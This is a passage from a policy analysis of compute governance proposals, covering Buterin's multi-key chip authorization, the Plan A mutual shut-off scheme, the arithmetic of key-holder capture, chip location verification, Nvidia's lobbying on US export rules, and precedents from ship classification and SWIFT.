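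Buterin wanted this property because he considers armed forces the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and he expects any government that passes a safety law to exempt its own. He admits the scheme is only a stopgap, because he thinks a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. He does not name the three bodies or explain how they would decide to stop signing.

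### A switch for each government

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a longer plan, *AI 2040*, on 9 July 2026. Its "Plan A" is a recommendation, not a prediction, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's call for a "verified slowdown" by the two countries.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a deal meant to work even if each side expects the other to cheat. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, contributed some of the plan's writing but speaks only for himself. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones, 98.5% of which the plan estimates could be found. The chips would go to licensed data centres that both countries could audit. Companies would still train and sell AI there,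 but only up to a ceiling on capability that both governments would raise together.

The chips would eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either government stop them at any time, as Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Cruder switches would be enough until that software was ready. A government that stopped the other's chips would expect the other to stop its chips in return. The plan calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine. Other countries would follow the rules in exchange for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth, but would have almost no vote.

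Other treaty drafts put less weight on switches. One would have a coalition led by the United States and China limit the size of training runs, track chips and check how the chips are used. Another sets out six layers of verification, each meant to catch cheating even if the others fail. Some strategists expect no agreement and would rely on each great power's ability to sabotage a rival's AI projects.

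### The decisions that hardware cannot make

Under any of these designs, people would still have to decide which chips to include, who holds the keys, what counts as a warning, who inspects, and when to restart the chips.

The body would have to decide which chips count, and that line is fairly easy to draw today. Alexander notes that the H100, a leading AI chip, costs about $40,000, far more than any phone or laptop, and that the largest training run spread across scattered machines has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model. The plan estimates that training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of all the world's phones and computers. But if production were heading for about twice its present level, the plan would consider limits on consumer chips, or a redesign, so the line would have to move.

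Chip designers would have the most to gain from influencing the definition, probably through early access to its drafters, as the largest banks had at Basel. They know what each chip can do, and each company would like its next product to fall just below the threshold. After the United States restricted exports of the fastest AI chips in 2022, Nvidia made slower versions for China that met the limits. This was legal and is not evidence of capture, but it shows how quickly a designer can respond to a numerical limit. Independent measurement would help. According to Alexander, American rules of January 2026 already require an outside laboratory to confirm that certain chips for sale to China are no faster than reported.

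**Who holds the keys.** A powerful state would be the most likely to interfere with the choice of key holders, through informal influence over funding and appointments. The United States obtained the dismissal of the head of the chemical weapons body in this way. Buterin's requirement that one body have no military ties offers limited protection, since NIST, a civilian agency, kept a suspect random-number generator in its standard at the NSA's urging. It would be more useful to ask where a key holder gets its money, staff and technical advice.

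**What counts as a warning.** Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that AI has no equivalent, and compares the situation to learning of a launch from a panel of experts notorious for disagreeing. Such a panel would get most of its evidence from AI companies, so dependence on industry data is the most likely route to capture. A company could withhold a test result or, as in Hakenes and Schnabel's model of banks, offer an explanation too complex for officials to challenge.

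States would apply pressure later, when the evidence had to be judged. In Plan A's scenario for 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI systems to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until China agrees that both countries will ban it. The scenario's general rule is that countries ban whatever a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", considers unsafe. The same critic objects that an agreement is supposed to replace this kind of bargaining with a procedure. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, replied that his team would welcome a better procedure, and that open research and case-by-case bargaining would already improve on the present situation.

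Buterin's design has one advantage here, because the chips stop unless officials act. That advantage may fade, because officials who have signed every week for three years will probably treat signing as routine, and a colleague who wants to withhold a signature will have to justify it.

**Who inspects.** Buterin would use random inspections, while Plan A would send each country's auditors into the other's data centres and chip factories. Rival inspectors are unlikely to become as deferential as the bank supervisors in New York, because they would want to find violations. But they would also have reason to spy or exaggerate, which would give the host an excuse to restrict them. The two countries' security agencies need the most watching, because they would control access to military sites and could tamper with the monitoring equipment, as the CIA and BND did with Crypto AG's machines. Plan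 A assumes that some cheating will succeed, but calculates that a country training AI on the untraced 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

**When to restart.** Chip owners would lose money every week the chips were off. AI companies and their host governments would demand a restart, and a government could back that demand with threats like those the United States made over the shipping carbon price. There would also be pressure to keep the chips off, since a country whose economy relied less on AI might welcome a long halt. Under Buterin's scheme, that country would need only one key holder to keep refusing.

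The default matters a great deal, as it did when the IMO kept its date for cleaner ship fuel. If a halt expired after six months unless all the key holders renewed it, companies would need to win over only one key holder to get the chips running again. If the halt lasted until all the key holders agreed to end it, one holdout could prolong it indefinitely.

In Plan A the equivalent decision is when to raise the ceiling. Plan A would pause AI capabilities at roughly the level of the most gifted humans for about ten years, starting in the mid-2030s. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that if the deal collapsed, the resulting race would be much faster and more dangerous than if there had never been a deal, because countries would have built up so much compute in the meantime. The longer the deal lasted, the more a government could gain by threatening to leave it.

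### Where pressure goes when nobody can be exempted

Under Buterin's signature scheme, the key holders make one public decision a week, and it has the same effect on everyone. This removes the decisions about particular parties that worry Engstrom, such as the FATF's choice of which countries to list. A cloud company cannot get a quiet extension for its own data centre, and a defence ministry cannot arrange for its chips to run while everyone else's are off.

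A party that wanted an exemption would therefore try to keep its hardware out of the scheme. It could lobby for a narrow definition of industrial hardware, build chips without the trusted part, or put pressure on the chip makers and cloud operators that install it. Buterin's target of cutting compute by 90% to 99% makes this attractive, because exempt chips would make up a much larger share of the compute still running. For example, if a halt stopped 95% of the world's compute, a government that had 1% of the total and kept all of it outside the scheme would see its share of running compute rise from 1% to 20%.

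The rest of the pressure would fall on the weekly decision. A regulator that could stop only the largest training runs would face opposition from a handful of AI companies. If it had to stop everything, hospitals, banks and airlines that used the same chips for harmless work would oppose it too. Their objections would be sincere and often right, so key holders might keep signing despite a serious warning, even if no one had captured them. Buterin expects the mere ability to pause to do developers little harm, which is plausible until someone proposes a pause.

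Plan A gives up much of this protection against favouritism. Its regulators would license customers, approve data centres and judge particular training methods, so companies could seek special treatment at each step. In return, regulators could stop one dangerous project without shutting down a hospital's computers. The plan relies on openness to limit favouritism, since companies would have to publish the research behind their models and basic facts about their training runs.

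### The arithmetic of three keys

Suppose that a party has an independent 0.2 chance of controlling each of Buterin's three key holders, and that a key holder nobody controls signs in ordinary weeks and refuses after a genuine warning. To keep the chips running despite all warnings, the party must control all three, and the chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%. To force a halt, it needs to control at least one, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.488, or 48.8%.

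Requiring every signature is therefore a strong defence against reckless running and a weak one against a malicious halt. A different number of keys changes the balance:

| Signatures needed | To keep chips running, capture | Chance | To force a halt, capture | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 4.0% | 1 | 36.0% |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 0.8% | 1 | 48.8% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 10.4% | 2 | 10.4% |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 0.7% | 2 | 26.3% |

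Compared with Buterin's rule, requiring four signatures out of five would protect slightly better against reckless running and much better against a malicious halt. This depends on finding five bodies that are each as hard to capture as the original three and as independent of one another.

Independence is the weakest assumption. International bodies often have the same main funder. The United States, for example, was a large contributor to both the WHO and the chemical weapons body. Bodies in the same city also answer to the same host government. To see the effect, let *s* be the chance that a shared funder or host ties the three together, so that one party controls either all of them or none. Each key holder's own chance stays at 0.2. The two results become:

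Chips run against all warnings: 0.2*s* + 0.008(1 − *s*)

At least one key holder can force a halt: 0.2*s* + 0.488(1 − *s*)

If *s* is 0.25 rather than 0, the chance of reckless running rises sevenfold, from 0.8% to 5.6%. At 0.5 it is 10.4%. When the three key holders are always captured together (*s* = 1), it reaches 20%, and the second and third signatures add no protection against it. The chance of a forced halt falls from 48.8% to 20% as *s* rises from 0 to 1. Giving the key holders separate funders and hosts makes reckless running less likely, but also gives a hostile state more separate targets.

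The figure of 0.2 is only an illustration, since no study of international bodies supplies a number for the chance of capture. The chance also probably differs between making a body keep signing and making it refuse. A refusal would stop computers everywhere within a week and attract worldwide scrutiny, while a captured body's signature would look like any other. If the chance of capture were 0.4 for signing and 0.05 for refusing, the chance of reckless running would be 6.4% and the chance of a forced halt would be 14.3%. These figures don't include the possibility that a state controlling one key holder might get what it wanted by threatening a halt.

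### What Washington and Beijing expect of each other

The AI Futures Project expects China to accept a deal because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. Its critic doubts that China's leaders see themselves as losing. The critic estimates that American AI models are about eight months ahead, but China leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity production. Kokotajlo concedes that China would have less reason to sign if it were catching up, but thinks the United States would then have more.

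Sceptics predict that China would capture the arrangement from inside. NIPP (2026), an American think tank, argues that China accepts the benefits of trade agreements and then uses its power to keep its partners from enforcing them. In a compute deal, the equivalent would be taking shared algorithms and access to data centres while obstructing inspectors.

A Chinese sceptic could make the opposite prediction, that Washington would use a safety body to preserve its lead. Some Americans have given grounds for this fear. Anthropic has argued for keeping the United States ahead and treats tight export controls on chips as central to doing so. Buterin criticizes a similar idea, that the United States should win the race and then force China to sign limits on its compute. A paper from Fudan University in Shanghai describes Washington as torn between protecting its technological lead and selling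 chips abroad.

These two fears are hard to satisfy together. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China would want access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment enforced by technology. He also notes that better verification does not settle who sets the thresholds or who inspects sites linked to the military.

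The two governments have talked more about AI in 2026 than the sceptics' arguments might suggest. At their September summit in Washington, presidents Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and agreed to create a communication channel for incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the next exchange would take place by November. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the governments had not specified which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other. Plan A likewise does not define a warning.

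The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. The clearest commitment was military. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's account was broader. The state news agency Xinhua said Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

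Neither government announced a limit on compute or a body to enforce one. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the agreement on weapons would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. The talks are some evidence that the two countries can agree on something about AI, but their agreements so far have not required either side to give up much computing power.

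Stone's theory suggests the same caution about a compute body, because both countries have good alternatives to joining one. They would probably refuse to let three international bodies switch off their chips, or insist on choosing the bodies. Plan A accepts this and openly gives the off switches to the two governments.

That arrangement would leave less room for secret capture by a great power, since each would already have the control it wanted, but either could still use its switch for unrelated ends. The critic of Plan A imagines China triggering the mutual destruction of compute because its economy depends less on AI chips than America's does. The critic also imagines Chinese leaders fearing that an unstable American president might trigger it on impulse. In either case, a smaller country whose hospitals and banks ran on the same chips would lose them, with no vote on the decision and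 no switch of its own.

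## Chip makers and cloud operators as the firms that must carry out authorization

Buterin's three key holders and Plan A's two governments would all depend on private firms to build the switch, namely AI chip designers, chip factories and cloud operators. These firms' cooperation matters most before an emergency, because a chip sold without the switch would keep running whatever the key holders decided.

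### What the firms would have to do

| Job | Who would do it | What outsiders would struggle to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Design the permission check into the chip | Designers such as Nvidia, AMD, Google and Huawei | How long the work really takes |
| Make and package the chip | Factories such as TSMC's, and packaging firms | How many chips they made, and for whom |
| Install keys | Designers and factories | Whether each chip holds the right keys |
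| Keep the firmware current | Designers | Whether an update alters the check |
| Report where chips are and who rents them | Designers and cloud operators | Who stands behind a customer's account |

Each chip would store a public key for each key holder, which would let it check that holder's signature but not produce one. It would also store its own secret key, to prove which chip it was. If governments replaced one of the key holders, the designer would have to send every chip a new public key in an update to its firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. Chips normally accept only firmware that their designer has signed, so a designer whose updates nobody else reviewed would have power close to that of a fourth key holder.

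A new chip takes several years to design. Firms can send new software to chips they have already sold, but they cannot add a physical part, so older hardware would have a weaker check or none. If a designer won a delay of one product generation, every chip sold in the meantime would stay outside the full scheme for as long as it lasted.

Plan A's inspections would cover chip buyers as well as factories and data centres, and buyers would need permission to resell chips, according to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander compares this with the American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. He thinks chips would be easier to regulate because they are made in fewer factories, owned by bigger companies. In January 2026 the American government had already required chip makers to check their customers' identities and physical security, and to show that those customers checked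 their own customers.

### A few firms at each stage

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips supplied over 60% of the world's AI compute, and that chips designed by Google and Amazon supplied much of the rest. Manufacturing is more concentrated still: TSMC, a Taiwanese company, made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors in 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, though Samsung and Intel have been trying to win its customers. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held about 63% of the cloud infrastructure market in 2025, counting every kind of cloud service. Many AI chips belong to "neoclouds", newer companies that mainly rent out AI hardware.

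Alexander is right that inspectors can cover a few large firms more easily than many small ones, but punishing one of those few firms also does more damage. If a drug regulator closes one factory, patients can usually buy another maker's pills, whereas nobody could replace TSMC or Nvidia within a year.

Chip makers and cloud operators would rarely need to refuse outright to carry out authorization in order to weaken it. A chip designer could claim that a check was infeasible, state the earliest date it could be ready, write the specification that everyone else had to follow, or keep the only records of where its chips were. American attempts to track exported chips already offer some evidence of how firms use these advantages.

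### Locating a chip

American law bars sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, but some have reached it through third countries. A location check could show whether a chip is still roughly where its buyer said it would be. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the leading method. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and officials measure the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so:

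greatest possible distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server (300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2). A chip that replies to a server in Singapore that quickly can't be in mainland China. A slower reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, since ordinary networks add delays. The method doesn't give the chip's exact address or reveal the data it is processing.

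The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, judged the method feasible, and its *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimates that setting it up and maintaining it for several years would cost under $1 million. The method provides little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse, so IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using it to decide which sites need a video check or a visit.

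The chip industry was much less confident in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress that would require such tracking, calling the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

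Foster wants his bill to pass, so his account of a private conversation is weak evidence by itself, but other facts support it. The bill as drafted would accept facility inspections or a company's signed statement as well as signals from the chip, and it is hard to see how all of these could be infeasible. On 30 November, less than three weeks after Foster's interview, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its own tool for verifying chips' identity and location. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia had introduced the tool in 2025 and that it already monitored more than 100,000 chips. The industry association may have been worried about a particular version of the requirement, but Nvidia's announcement contradicted its broad claim of infeasibility about eight months after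 the claim was made.

Nvidia acted before the law took effect, so it also wrote the first specification. According to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, its Fleet Intelligence software runs on the customer's servers, has no remote switch, and sends its data to a cloud platform that Nvidia manages. Government auditors would therefore start from records in Nvidia's system. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

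### The Chip Security Act

In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing a bill that would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. House and Senate leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, and on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval it needed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The defence bill still had to pass, as it has every year for more than half a century.

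The bill would not create a shut-off. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes a clause under which the Act cannot be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause matches what Nvidia has publicly asked for, but that does not show that Nvidia got it included. It could also have won over legislators who distrust such switches for other reasons.

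Foster plans to go further next year. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) describes his proposal to require a licence to operate an advanced chip. The chip would have to verify the licence before connecting. That would be a national form of compute authorization, with the American government as the only key holder. His party takes control of the House in January, which improves the bill's chances there.

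### Nvidia's record on export rules

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Nvidia called it a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret" (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia blasts Biden's new AI restrictions as 'misguided'*). In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Allied governments had also protested, so Nvidia's influence on the decision is uncertain.

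A month before that decision, the Commerce Department had required a licence for exports to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Nvidia expected the requirement to cost it up to $5.5 billion, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). In July, days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump, Nvidia said the government would grant the licences.

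In 2025, Nvidia publicly rejected shut-off controls soon after China's internet regulator summoned it over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. Some American policymakers were also asking for controls on exported chips at the time. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes the company's reply that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them. This objection has some force, since a switch that stopped chips everywhere would be a target for anyone who could steal the keys. But Nvidia directed much of its argument at secret backdoors, and a shut-off under a treaty could be public and open to outside review.

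Late in 2025 Nvidia led a campaign, with White House support, that removed the Gain AI Act from the defence bill. The act would have let American customers buy advanced chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose it. In December Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a chip more powerful than the H20, to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% fee to the government. Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China* reports that the Commerce Department then replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review.

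The removal of the Gain AI Act is the best evidence of influence, because Nvidia pushed for that specific result and got it. Newsday links the H200 licences to Huang's closeness to the president, but the government also gained the fee. Whether either decision was capture depends on whether selling older chips to China harms American security, which officials and legislators still dispute. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese buyers have ordered few H200s, so Nvidia's victory may have been worth less than it expected.

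### The November rule and the smuggling crackdown

Chinese companies had also been renting time on American chips in data centres abroad. On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule against this, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect four days later. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China or some twenty other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

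The rule relies on firms to enforce it. An exporter must obtain records of how a foreign data centre checked who owns its customers. If the data centre will not supply them, officials presume that the exporter knew of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chips already installed may need new authorization if the operator changes who uses them, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Factories and packaging firms also need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the American government has approved or authorized the designer.

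Officials wrote this rule quickly and over opposition inside the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council, though BIS normally writes its own rules. The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had asked Congress for new powers over the practice, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A cloud operator could challenge the rule in court, but Nvidia has promised to implement it and has urged Congress to pass a law confirming it.

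Nvidia's change of position followed a smuggling scandal. American prosecutors are investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia, over suspected smuggling of chips to China. Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of a relationship with a Megaspeed executive, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. There is no public evidence that the relationship affected Nvidia's compliance, and Megaspeed says it obeys export law. The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department's inquiry into Megaspeed moved to the Justice Department after a senior Nvidia executive contacted Commerce officials. The timing does not show what the executive wanted or whether the contact caused the move.

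Trump then ordered a crackdown on companies suspected of smuggling Nvidia's chips to China. According to Business Today, it was the third time in 2026 that he had authorized such action, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly opposed it. It is unclear why the first two orders were not enough. Nvidia had called the amount of diversion insignificant in October, but CSIS reports allegations that Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. Both claims are hard to check without records held by the manufacturers and their customers.

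### Inspectors whom shipowners pay

Governments have relied on private firms to inspect ships since the nineteenth century. Classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register and the American Bureau of Shipping, set technical rules for hulls and machinery and check that ships meet them. Many countries that register ships also authorize the societies to issue the safety certificates that treaties require. Shipowners choose and pay their society, and can switch to another.

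The oil tanker Erika broke up off Brittany in December 1999 and polluted about 400 kilometres of coast. It had switched classification societies the year before, from Bureau Veritas of France to RINA of Italy. A Paris court convicted RINA in 2008, along with the oil company Total and others, finding that the society had renewed the ship's certificate hastily and under commercial pressure. France's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012. After the tanker Prestige sank in 2002, Spain sued the American Bureau of Shipping in New York and lost, because an appeals court found too little evidence that the society had been reckless.

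Regulators responded by checking the classification societies that inspect ships. The EU can now fine a society or withdraw its recognition, and European port authorities publish how often they detain ships for faults that a society should have caught. The largest societies agreed on rules to stop owners avoiding overdue repairs by switching societies. These societies write common technical requirements through their own association, and in 2009 they promised the EU's competition authority that they would open the association's membership and working groups to outsiders. Losses of large ships have fallen from more than 200 a year in the early 1990s to 27 in 2024, according to the insurer Allianz. Better ships and navigation explain much of the decline, but losses would probably not have fallen so far if shipowners had wholly corrupted the system.

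Nvidia has the same conflict of interest when it checks neoclouds, because it sells them chips. But it risks less business by being strict than a classification society does, because a neocloud can't easily replace Nvidia's chips with another designer's. The risk of leniency is greater with auditors that cloud operators choose for themselves.

### SWIFT and the Iranian banks

SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative owned by its member banks, carries payment messages between more than 11,000 banks and other institutions. It describes itself as politically neutral. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain SWIFT's records, some of which it kept at a data centre in Virginia. The public learned of this only in 2006.

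Governments later made SWIFT cut off some of its users. In March 2012, as the US Congress considered sanctions on SWIFT, the EU ordered it to stop serving the Iranian banks on the EU's sanctions list. SWIFT disconnected about thirty banks and reconnected most of them in 2016, after the agreement on Iran's nuclear programme.

The United States then left the agreement and restored its sanctions in November 2018. The EU opposed this and had forbidden European companies to comply, but SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system. SWIFT's members needed access to dollars, so the United States, which could cut them off, prevailed over Belgium, where SWIFT had its headquarters.

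### Which precedent fits AI chips

Chip makers, like SWIFT, have obeyed determined governments. American export law applies to foreign factories that use American technology. When Washington extended that law in 2020, TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei, then one of its largest customers. Nvidia accepted the November rule within two weeks, although it had warned in July that new limits on remote access could have "a material impact on our business", as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports.

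The comparison with SWIFT understates Nvidia's influence over what the government demands. Iranian payments were a small part of the banks' business, while Nvidia has billions of dollars at stake in China and has repeatedly won softer rules. Nvidia suffered a setback in November 2026, when a scandal had made its position hard to defend. A firm with this much at stake will probably follow clear orders, but it will work hard to keep the government from issuing them.

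The events of 2018 are a warning for any international body that hopes to command these firms. If three key holders required Nvidia to install a check and the US government forbade it, Nvidia would obey the government. The body could act only through governments with power over the firms, at least until the check was inside the chips.

Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries in the technology supply chain, could extend that power. It began in December 2025 with Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration promising to protect AI supply chains and stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology, according to VOA (2026). The nine were the original five plus the United Kingdom, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Taiwan, home of TSMC, did not sign, and neither did the Netherlands, home of ASML,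 the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

Membership has not protected partners from American rules. Singapore signed the declaration, but a rule BIS announced the same day made it one of five countries to which most exports of advanced chips now need a licence. The rule also restricted sales to the United Arab Emirates, and Israeli chip designers cannot qualify for the "authorized" status that makes manufacturing easier, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The group looks more like a way to coordinate around American decisions than a body that could make its own. China's foreign ministry responded to the declaration by opposing "closed, exclusive groupings", in VOA's paraphrase.

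China's own chip industry limits American power over implementers. Huawei designs AI chips, and SMIC, a partly state-owned Chinese manufacturer, makes them. The US government can keep some technology from both firms but can't order them to install a check. The Chinese government could, so a worldwide scheme would need each government to command its own implementers and let the other verify the result. If only American-designed chips had a shut-off, a halt would leave Chinese chips running, and an American president would be unlikely to agree to it.

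How soon this matters depends on how good Chinese chips become. Bessent has said that China is "probably many years behind", though he was defending the administration's policy at the time. Congress is trying to keep it behind through the Match Act, another part of the defence package, which would press allies to limit sales of chipmaking equipment to China. But restrictions also push Chinese customers towards domestic suppliers. Something similar happened in payments. Russia built its own messaging network after Western governments threatened in 2014 to cut it off from SWIFT, and China opened a separate system for payments in its currency in 2015. Both are still much smaller than SWIFT. A shut-off that Washington could use alone would give buyers in China, and perhaps elsewhere, a strong reason to choose chips without one.
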